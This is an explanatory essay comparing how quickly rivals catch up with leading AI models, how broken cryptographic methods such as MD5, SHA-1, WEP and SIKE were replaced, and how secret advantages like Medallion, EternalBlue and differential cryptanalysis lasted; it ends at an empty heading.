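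Open-weight models were much further behind. In June, GLM-5.2 kept pace with an older Anthropic model until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The simulated network also had no defenders, so even a model that completes every step might fail against a well-protected company.

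If the estimate holds, defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly 120 to 210 days before attackers can download something similar. That is plenty of time for an organisation that patches at Verizon's median of 43 days, but far too little for health care, which averages 491. Open-weight models are already useful to attackers in some tasks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

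### How rivals catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with less computing power keep up with the leaders. They can reproduce the leaders' methods from publications and other clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because rivals can then put money and people into an approach they might otherwise have considered too risky. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek took 130 days to release R1, which scored higher than either of them on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

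Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, but they move in both directions. The richest companies can also outbid the others for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Training on a stronger model's outputs probably helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to other models. Results get worse as the model being trained gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent, a somewhat smaller model trained on its outputs scored 73, and a very small one scored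 29. A developer can also prevent this copying by keeping its best model private.

None of these methods removes the need for hardware. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch guesses that training on a rival's outputs cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It therefore doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully catch up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have a lot of computing power, which helps explain why they overtake one another more easily than smaller companies overtake them. Their advantage may grow if they can run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research.

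### Hidden leads and slower followers

Release dates can hide how far ahead a developer is internally. Epoch dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024, three days after the release of o1, but OpenAI did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. In between, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the best public model. If the December version of o3 was about as good as the one released in April, OpenAI never actually lost the lead.

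Mythos Preview is a larger example of the same problem. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, but Epoch AI's July table had no score for it, so OpenAI appeared to be ahead throughout the spring. A company that wanted to turn an internal lead into a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best model out of such tables. The lag between companies' best internal models may therefore be much longer than the lag measured from public records.

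Benchmarks can also make followers look closer than they are. When two models both score nearly 100 per cent on a test, it cannot show which is better. Epoch reduces this problem by adding harder tests, but success on tests still doesn't guarantee success at work. A month after o1's release, R1 scored only 3 points below it. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is probably exaggerated, but it suggests the practical lag was longer than the scores implied.

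Most published lags also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which could be longer if the follower runs short of chips. The 90-day median for leading companies avoids this problem because it counts forward from each release, but it covers only a handful of very well-funded firms.

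Other developers can be much slower. Mistral, a leading French AI company, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, and it scored about the same as o1 did in December 2024, 16 months earlier. Most companies and governments don't train such models. Open-weight releases let them catch up cheaply, but only if another developer decides to publish. A long run of AISI's simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Anthropic models it was tested against.

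## Case histories of cryptographic attacks and replacement standards

A company whose AI model has fallen behind can catch up by releasing a better one. Replacing a broken method of encryption usually takes longer, because people who exchange messages have to change methods together, and the old method stays dangerous for as long as anyone accepts it. Four dates for each case show where the time went:

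| Method | Public attack | Replacement available | Official withdrawal | Disappearance from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE | July 2022 | Kyber, chosen in July 2022 and standardised in August 2024 | Never approved, so nothing to withdraw | Never widely used |
| WEP | 2001 | 2003 (WPA) and 2004 (WPA2) | 2004 | Gradual, and still common in the late 2000s |
| MD5 | 2004 | 1995 (SHA-1) and 2002 (SHA-2) | 2011, for signatures | Incomplete, with a practical attack on a remaining use in 2024 |
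| SHA-1 | 2005 in theory, 2017 in practice | 2002 (SHA-2) | 2013 for most new signatures, end of 2030 for other US federal uses | 2017 for new website certificates, incomplete elsewhere |
| RSA and elliptic-curve methods | 1994 in theory, none in practice | August 2024 | After 2035 | Under way |

SIKE, RSA and elliptic-curve methods let two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can monitor. RSA and elliptic-curve methods can also sign documents. WEP encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a document of any length into a short code.

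Of the five, only WEP had no replacement ready when a practical attack appeared. For the others, specialists had already done most of the work on a replacement, and the remaining delay came from getting people to use it.

### SIKE, broken before anyone depended on it

SIKE was a candidate in a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose encryption methods that should withstand a large quantum computer. On 5 July 2022, NIST picked another candidate, Kyber, for general use and advanced SIKE to a fourth round as a possible addition.

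Twenty-five days later, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2022) showed how to recover SIKE's secret keys from extra information that its users publish. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) stressed that the attack was practical. The accompanying program broke the smallest version of SIKE in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. After revisions, the program broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Nine days after the first posting, Pope (2022) described an independent version of the program in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

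The official process was slower than the table suggests. FedScoop reported in 2022 that researchers in Bristol had proposed a second attack, but that NIST's final decision on the fourth-round candidates was still 18 to 24 months away, which gave SIKE's designers time to look for a repair. They did not find one, and they acknowledged on NIST's page for the candidates that SIKE is insecure and should not be used. NIST chose a different candidate, HQC, in March 2025.

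The delay did no harm because almost no product relied on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had tested it in 2019 but combined it with a conventional method so that an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

Castryck and Decru note that the protocol underlying SIKE dates from 2011, so 11 years of public study had not been enough to prove SIKE safe. If the attack had come ten years later, after manufacturers had built SIKE into their products, anyone who had recorded messages protected by SIKE alone could have read them with an ordinary computer. A public competition can prevent this by encouraging people to attack a method before others depend on it.

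### MD5 and the Flame malware

To sign a document digitally, a computer signs the document's hash. If two documents have the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5, which they found by choosing small differences between two messages that cancel out during the calculation. SHA-1 and SHA-2 were available as replacements.

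Many users stayed with MD5 because the first collisions seemed hard to exploit. In 2008 the cryptanalyst Marc Stevens and several colleagues used a collision to trick a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, into signing a harmless certificate with the same MD5 hash as a dangerous one. The dangerous one would have let them impersonate any secure website. The authority stopped using MD5 for new certificates almost immediately, and in 2011 the body that sets internet standards declared MD5 unacceptable for signatures.

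Microsoft had overlooked that its licensing system for remote-desktop software was still signing customers' certificates with MD5. The makers of Flame, a spying program that researchers found in the Middle East in May 2012, used an MD5 collision to make one of these signatures appear to authorize them to issue Microsoft software. According to Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Flame then intercepted other computers' requests to Windows Update and infected those computers with what looked like a genuine update.

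The forged certificate was valid from February 2010. Microsoft blocked it in June 2012, within days of Flame's discovery, so the repair was quick once someone noticed the intrusion. The attackers needed only one system that still signed with MD5, and defenders had not found them all despite nearly eight years of public warnings.

A company can protect its own machines from an ordinary software flaw by installing a patch, but it can't fully protect them from a broken hash function by acting alone. A company that stopped using MD5 in 2005 was still vulnerable to Flame, because its Windows computers trusted Microsoft's signatures and Microsoft was still using MD5. Issuers have to stop signing with the broken function, and everyone else has to stop accepting the old signatures. Even then, some uses are overlooked. RADIUS, a protocol that many networks use to check logins, still relied on MD5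 in 2024, when researchers published a practical attack on it.

### SHA-1 and its two successors

SHA-1, in use since 1995, produces a 160-bit hash, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described a method that would need about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. This was still too much computation to carry out at the time. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual collision in February 2017, so users had 12 years' warning.

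Users had a replacement for SHA-1 before anyone knew of a serious weakness in SHA-1. NIST had published SHA-2 in 2002 because the US government had just adopted a new encryption standard, AES, with keys of up to 256 bits, and wanted hash functions of matching strength.

SHA-2 had a similar internal structure to MD5 and SHA-1, and cryptographers feared that the attacks of 2004 and 2005 might extend to it. NIST therefore announced a competition in 2007 for an additional hash function. It received 64 entries, chose the winner in 2012 and published it as SHA-3 in 2015. By then SHA-2 had held up well, and most people who gave up SHA-1 moved to SHA-2. The competition did little to speed up the retirement of SHA-1, but it gave users an alternative if SHA-2 failed too. SHA-3 works quite differently inside, so a new attack on SHA-2 would probably not affect it.

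NIST advised against SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), disallowed most such uses in 2013. Website operators were slower to switch. Older versions of Windows XP could not handle SHA-2 certificates, so a shop that switched early would have turned away some customers. Browser makers eventually forced the change by announcing that they would warn visitors about sites still using SHA-1. SecurityWeek reports that certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, less than eight weeks before the first collision. If the collision had come slightly sooner or the change slightly later, criminals might have been able to repeat the 2008 trick against websites.

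The federal deadline for ending all remaining uses of SHA-1 is the end of 2030, 25 years after the first theoretical attack. That 25-year span overstates the danger, because many uses of SHA-1 do not depend on collisions being hard to find. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* gives two examples, checking messages with a shared secret key and generating random numbers. The policy quoted by NIST (2022) allowed agencies to keep using SHA-1 to verify old signatures even after it required them to stop making new ones.

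NIST expects that some people will need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle information protected earlier, so an algorithm's complete disappearance is a poor test of whether the response to an attack worked. The date when attackers lose their last valuable target is more useful, but it is hard to identify because historians usually learn that such targets remain only when an attack such as Flame exploits one.

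### WEP and the limits of old equipment

WEP was part of the original Wi-Fi standard of 1997. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work out the network's key, because WEP fed closely related keys into its cipher. By 2007 researchers in Darmstadt could do this in less than a minute.

Engineers knew how to build a much stronger replacement, but the chips in existing laptops and wireless routers were too limited to run it. They responded in two stages. The first, WPA, was introduced in 2003. It kept WEP's cipher, so owners could often install it as a software update, but it changed the key for every packet of data. It also checked for tampering, using a method simple enough for the old chips. This check was so weak that a router had to shut down its network for a minute if it detected two forged packets in quick succession.

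WPA2 followed in 2004 with AES encryption and usually required new equipment. The engineering body responsible for the standard deprecated WEP the same year, advising against its further use. From 2006, the Wi-Fi industry's trade association required WPA2 in every newly certified device.

Owners had little reason to replace a router that still worked. In 2005 thieves broke into the wireless network of a shop owned by the American retailer TJX, which still used WEP. They later stole the details of more than 45 million payment cards, which no change to the network could then recover. The card industry did not ban WEP from payment systems until mid-2010, nine years after the attack on WEP became public.

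WPA, a temporary repair for WEP, protected people who would otherwise have kept using WEP until they bought new equipment. But it also gave them a reason to delay buying that equipment, and researchers published a first attack on WPA's encryption in 2008.

Designers now try to make such replacements easier. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to change cryptographic algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure without interrupting operation. Some devices still cannot change algorithms. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of sensitive government systems to isolate and monitor any they cannot fix immediately.

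### Replacing RSA before a quantum computer can break it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and solve related problems, which would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The attack has been public for more than 30 years, but no publicly known machine is large enough to carry it out. Unlike the other attacks described here, it requires new hardware that is difficult to build, which gives defenders time to respond.

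NIST began its competition for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, is based on Kyber and lets computers agree on a secret key. The other two are for digital signatures. The main deadlines, as of December 2026, are:

| Who must act | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Full migration of its own services | 2027 |
| Google | Full migration of its own services | 2029 |
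| US agencies, for their most sensitive systems | Quantum-resistant key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| US agencies, for their most sensitive systems | Quantum-resistant signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic-curve methods deprecated | After 2030 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic-curve methods disallowed | After 2035 |

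President Trump set the deadlines for sensitive systems in an executive order signed on 22 June 2026. The order cannot bind state governments, universities or operators of critical infrastructure, though it extends some requirements to federal contractors (Goldberg and Voci, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). NIST confirmed its own dates in October. Organisations may keep using a deprecated method at their own risk, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Deprecation will apply to RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, so organisations cannot avoid it by choosing longer keys (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

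The schedule allows about 11 years from the first standards to the final date. This is ambitious, since Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years.

The time available can also shrink without any new hardware. Cloudflare's *2025年のポスト量子インターネットの現状* (2025), a review of the transition, describes how Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, reduced the estimated size of a quantum computer able to break a common RSA key from 20 million qubits, the basic units of such a machine, to less than one million. If engineers doubled the number of qubits every 18 months, a twentyfold reduction would save

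1.5 × log₂(20) ≈ 6.5 years

Cloudflare rounds this to seven years, which moves its illustrative date from 2052 to 2045. It presents the calculation as a guess, and the assumed doubling rate is faster than any Google has demonstrated. Still, one software improvement brought the date forward by as much as several years of engineering would have. In April 2026 further research led Cloudflare to set 2029 as its own target, which it later brought forward again.

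### Why recorded messages remain at risk

When a browser opens a secure connection, the browser and the website each choose a secret number and send the other a value calculated from it. Each combines its own secret with the value it receives, and both arrive at the same key, which they use to encrypt the rest of the conversation. An eavesdropper can record the two exchanged values and the encrypted conversation, but an ordinary computer cannot work backwards from those values to the secrets.

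The owner of a large quantum computer could take a recording of an encrypted conversation made years earlier, calculate one of the secret numbers the two computers used to agree on a key, derive the key and read the conversation. This would work even if both computers had deleted their keys long before, because the recording contains everything the calculation needs. The conversation's own encryption can remain strong, since the weakness is only in how the computers agreed on the key. NIST does not plan to replace AES, for example.

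A website that adopts ML-KEM protects its future connections, but it cannot do anything about recordings that somebody else already has. Suppose an organisation switches in year M, its messages have to stay secret for L years, and somebody can break the old method in year Q. The number of years of traffic at risk is then

M − (Q − L)

or zero if this is negative. Take a hospital that switches in 2032 and holds records that must remain private for 25 years. If the old method fails in 2040, everything recorded between 2015 and 2032 is at risk, or 17 years of traffic. Switching in 2028 would reduce this to 13 years. If better quantum software brought the break forward to 2033, the hospital would have 24 years of traffic at risk even though its own schedule had not changed. A shop that switches in 2032 and whose messages matter for only five years would have nothing at risk if the break came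 in 2040, but four years of traffic if it came in 2033.

Spies have waited decades to read intercepted messages before. American codebreakers began working on Soviet telegrams in 1943 and discovered that the Soviet Union had issued some pages of its supposedly single-use keys twice. The mistake affected mainly messages from the 1940s, but the Americans were still extracting information from them in 1980. The Soviet Union had corrected its procedures long before then, but this did not protect the earlier telegrams.

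Recorded traffic makes even a short advantage valuable. Suppose one government had the only working quantum computer for a year before everyone else finished replacing RSA. After that year it could read few new messages, but it could keep decrypting its old recordings for as long as they were of interest. In the earlier formula for total gain, the usable period for new traffic would be one year, and most of the benefit would be a lasting gain.

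How much recorded traffic a quantum computer could decrypt depends on its speed. Gidney's design would need up to a week for each RSA key, or about 50 keys a year. On older secure websites, one such key could decrypt every recorded visit. Newer connections use a fresh key each time, so the machine's owner would have to break them one by one. The first machine would probably be much more useful against a limited number of chosen targets than for reading everyone's old email.

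Nobody can say how much encrypted traffic governments have stored to decrypt later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting it, but does not give a quantity. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told congressional staff in November that governments often pay for security only after an incident, and that "we lose" if they do so here.

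### How far the replacement has spread

Websites and browsers changed their key agreement first because recorded traffic could be decrypted later. At the start of 2024, under 3 per cent of human browser traffic to Cloudflare had quantum-resistant protection. The share passed half in October 2025 and 60 per cent by February 2026. By December it had reached 73 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

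This was much faster than the replacement of SHA-1. A few companies make most of the world's browsers, and they can change them through automatic updates. Browser makers also did not have to wait for every website to change, because Cloudflare could switch on the new method for millions of its customers at once. Users did not have to do anything.

The figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare has no copy of a page, it fetches the page from the customer's own server over a second connection. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that the share of those servers able to use the new method rose from under 1 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 10 per cent in February 2026. It was 18 per cent in December. An eavesdropper on the second connection might therefore record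 a page that was well protected on the first. Cloudflare attributes much of the recent growth to new versions of widely used encryption software that turn the method on by default, so administrators get it with a routine upgrade, and those who rarely upgrade will get it last, as they do with patches.

Cloudflare has data only on its own customers, and its scans test whether a server can use the new method, not whether it does. Factories, hospitals and aircraft systems are probably much further behind than websites.

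Signatures have barely begun to change. They are less urgent, because forging a signature in 2040 does not let anyone impersonate a bank in 2026. They are also harder to replace, because the new ones are large. The figures from Regenscheid (2026), who works on the standards at NIST, give 384 bytes for an RSA signature and 2,420 for the smallest version of the main replacement, whose public keys take up 1,312 bytes. A typical secure web connection involves about five signatures and two public keys, so the new ones would add up to

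5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

before the browser received any of the page. Cloudflare plans to use a more compact kind of certificate, which it expects to make connections about as fast as they are now. There is no such easy answer for satellite navigation or for messages between vehicles, where Regenscheid expects the larger signatures to cause significant difficulty.

Delay could still be dangerous. If a quantum computer able to break current signatures arrived before software makers had replaced them, its owner could forge updates as Flame's makers did. A car or industrial controller built today may still check updates with the old method in the 2040s.

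### Attacks that nobody has published

The first column of the opening table gives the date each attack became public, but somebody may have known of it earlier. Codebreaking agencies have good reason to keep their best methods secret, as they did for years with differential cryptanalysis and the first public-key encryption. The table does not include attacks that are still secret.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new mathematical results about lattices, the structures on which ML-KEM relies. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the lifetime of the galaxy. Anthropic says in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. However,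 SIKE's sudden collapse is a reason not to rely on one kind of mathematics. HQC, which does not use lattices, is an alternative to ML-KEM, as SHA-3 is to SHA-2.

Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the methods or the companies. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying the warning concerned something other than Anthropic's published results. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. The next day, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

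Outsiders cannot judge from the warning how serious the discoveries are. If the companies had told nobody, there would be no public record of the discoveries, and if a foreign laboratory has found the same weaknesses, its government may prefer to exploit them. The warning does show that defenders can begin to respond before an attack is public. It also means that a future historian who measures the response from the date of publication will underestimate how long it took.

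Flame is a rare case in which a secret method was discovered. Stevens had published his own method for producing MD5 collisions in June 2009, and at first he assumed that Flame's makers had copied it. When he examined the forged certificate, he found an unpublished variant, and he told CWI that designing it had required "world-class cryptanalysis". He could study the variant only because somebody had found the malware. Flame's makers may have developed it shortly before the certificate's start date in 2010, or they may have been using it for years against targets who never noticed.

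## Case histories of advantages that lasted for years

Flame's makers may have used their secret method for years, but nobody else knows how long. In a few other cases, former insiders, journalists and court documents have revealed more. Medallion, a private investment fund, reportedly made a profit every year for 31 years. IBM and the NSA kept a powerful way of attacking ciphers to themselves for about 16 years. Both are strong counterexamples to the idea that rivals soon catch up. But Medallion's managers changed their methods over that time, and IBM and the NSA had few competitors in public research. Neither advantage is known to have brought its holder close to dominance.

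### Medallion, a fund that stays small

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies in 1982. He looked for statistical patterns in prices. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the firm's Medallion fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman made the figures public in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed them in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* and, according to PWL Capital (2020), calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018, or by about 63 per cent a year.

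Medallion's average return of 66 per cent is stronger evidence of skill than its unbroken run of profits. If a fund has a three-in-four chance of making money each year, about one such fund in 7,500 will do so 31 years in a row, and there have been thousands of hedge funds, so one could have such a run by luck. Luck is a very poor explanation for the size of the average return. Cornell also found that Medallion's returns tended to move against the stock market, so the fund did not earn them by holding risky shares while prices rose.

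Nobody could have turned $100 into $398.7 million, because Renaissance pays out the fund's profits and limits its size, in recent years to around $10 billion. If it had let $10 billion grow at 63 per cent a year, the fund would have reached about $1.3 trillion after 10 years and $180 trillion after 20, more than twice the value of all the world's listed shares in 2018.

Long before that, the fund's own trades would have used up its opportunities. Suppose it expects a share to rise by 10 cents, and every 10,000 shares it buys raise its average purchase price by 1 cent. If it buys 50,000 shares, it makes 5 cents on each, or $2,500 in total. If it buys 90,000, it makes 1 cent on each, or $900, and if it buys 100,000, it makes nothing. A larger fund would earn less money in total, as well as a lower percentage return.

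Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which hold more money and trade less often than Medallion, and it has not been able to repeat Medallion's success with them. The Renaissance Institutional Equities fund lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, while Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that the fund made up six months of losses with a 9.2 per cent gain in July 2026. By the end of October it was up 12.3 per cent for the year, and the firm's Institutional Diversified Alpha fund was up 22.4 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. These were good results in a year when many competitors lost money, but they were far below Medallion's average.

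Secrecy also protects Medallion. Renaissance's employees sign contracts that forbid them to reveal its methods, and they own most of the fund, so they would lose money if a competitor copied those methods. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes several other reasons Zuckerman gives for the fund's success. These include talented staff, better data, cheap borrowing and trading at a medium speed, which keeps the fund out of races that last a few microseconds.

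No single method accounts for Medallion's whole record. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* says Simons began with currencies in 1978 and had early success with simple bets that prices would return to their average. Medallion's returns rose sharply after 1995, when his colleagues Robert Mercer and Peter Brown worked out how to trade shares profitably. The fund probably still has an advantage, but outsiders can't tell which of its current methods are old and which are recent replacements.

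### Jane Street and the Indian options dispute

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, has been even more profitable in recent years. Its net trading revenue reached a record $39.6 billion in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). A lawsuit gave outsiders a rare look at what may happen when a rival obtains a trading firm's strategy.

In April 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders, Doug Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had left Jane Street for Millennium earlier that year. It accused them of taking a secret strategy for trading Indian options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index. The strategy earned $1 billion in 2023 (Claims Journal, 2024). Jane Street said it had spent tens of millions of dollars over several years developing the strategy,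 and alleged that the strategy's profits fell by 50 per cent in March 2024, after Millennium began using it (The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets*).

If the allegation is correct, a rival took half the profits from an expensive strategy within months of hiring two people. The defendants denied there was any secret to steal, and the traders said they had relied on experience and expertise, without secret algorithms or automated signals. Their lawyers also said Jane Street's Indian options team had posted record results in the months after the traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024).

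Both sides could be right about the profits. India's options market had grown enormously in five years, so Jane Street might have captured a smaller share of a larger total. A single bad month is also weak evidence, because trading profits vary a lot. The judge initially doubted that Jane Street had identified a trade secret, but he later dismissed the defendants' claim that the firm had sued in bad faith. The parties settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the strategy was secret or why its profits had fallen.

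The suit also drew attention to how much Jane Street was earning in India, where many small investors were losing money on options. In July 2025 the Indian markets regulator, SEBI, accused the firm of manipulating prices. According to Fortune (2025), Jane Street allegedly used large sums on days when index options expired to move the prices of shares and futures, which were traded relatively little. This allegedly misled small investors and let the firm build much larger, profitable positions in the busier options market. Jane Street disputed the findings and, according to Global Trading, had told SEBI that it made the trades to manage its overall exposure to price changes.

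It isn't publicly known whether these trades were part of the strategy in the lawsuit, because the details were hidden in the court filings. If SEBI is right, some of Jane Street's Indian profits came from its size, and a competitor with equally good software but less money could not have earned them. But the regulator could respond, and did about 15 months after the suit began.

Neither dispute did lasting damage to Jane Street's total revenue. The firm took in $14.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2024, more than in any previous full year, and $39.6 billion in 2025. The $1 billion that the Indian strategy earned in 2023 equals about a fortieth of the 2025 figure. A firm with so many other sources of income can lose an advantage that would have been extremely valuable to a smaller competitor and still have a record year.

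### EternalBlue, a secret that others took over

The NSA used EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Daily Herald, that relies on unnamed former employees. This is slightly less than the average of 6.9 years in Ablon and Bogart's private collection. However, they count from an exploit's discovery, and nobody has said exactly when the NSA found EternalBlue. Schneier infers in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that it was after 2010.

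The NSA used the exploit repeatedly without losing it, so in Axelrod and Iliev's terms it had very high stealth. If its stealth had been 0.1, as in their die-roll example, its chance of surviving five years of use would have been one in 100,000. That stealth is surprising, because early versions often crashed the target's computer. Until the agency made the exploit more stable, a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

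One former employee called the intelligence from the exploit "unreal". But the flaw also existed in American computers. Another former employee said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable. Officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw and decided to keep it secret.

A theft ended the NSA's exclusive use of the EternalBlue exploit. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published a first batch of the agency's stolen hacking tools, and the NSA eventually learned that EternalBlue had been stolen too. A former official said the tools had already lost some of their intelligence value by August, so the government had less reason to stay silent. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. About a month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so attackers no longer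 needed the skill to write such an exploit.

On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, and disrupted British hospitals and Brazilian tax offices. Another destructive program, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw on 27 June, as The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reports. By then the patch had been available for more than three months.

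The exploit therefore remained useful to others after the NSA lost its advantage. CyberScoop quoted a former NSA analyst in 2017 who expected spies and criminals to use it for years. Task & Purpose reports that state hackers from North Korea, Russia and China later did so and caused billions of dollars in damage. Slow patching, which had not mattered while only the NSA knew of the flaw, now helped its adversaries. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to weigh its own gains against the damage others could do with it after a leak, and the damage can be greater.

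### Differential cryptanalysis, 16 years ahead of public research

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes an advantage that lasted about three times as long. Coppersmith had worked on DES, a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. The designers already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a method powerful against many ciphers, which they called the T attack.

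DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it combines part of the message with part of the secret key and looks up the result in eight fixed tables, called S-boxes. It combines them with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A codebreaker can encrypt two messages and compare them. If the messages have bits a and b in the same position, and the key bit there is k, then

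(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out when the codebreaker compares the two inputs to a table, so the codebreaker knows how they differ without knowing the inputs themselves. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, the codebreaker can guess how the messages will differ in the next round and each round after that. When the two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, the codebreaker can deduce part of the key.

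IBM's designers chose the tables to make such guesses unreliable. For any input difference, a table gives the same output difference for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, so each guess is right at most a quarter of the time. The designers also made sure that a prediction involves an average of at least 1.6 tables a round, or about 19 tables over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to predict. If the guesses are independent, they are all correct at most once in 4^19 attempts, or about 275 billion. The version of the attack that outside researchers later published needed even more. The victim's own machine would have had to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

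The US government published DES in full but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept those reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed an attack that DES was built to resist and weakened the American lead in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected the designers of hiding a deliberate weakness. Some worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but for years nobody published the attack.

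Parts of differential cryptanalysis appeared in 1988, when Bert den Boer attacked FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method that year, and it became fully public in 1990. They reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds, but DES has 16. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design and acknowledged having strong opinions about it, but this narrow margin makes his account more believable.

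The secret mostly helped DES users, who got a stronger cipher without knowing why it was stronger. It is unknown how much it helped the NSA read other people's messages. FEAL's weaknesses suggest the method could have been valuable against foreign ciphers whose designers had never heard of it, but Coppersmith does not describe any such use. He states that the people involved expected publishing the method to reduce a national advantage.

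### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

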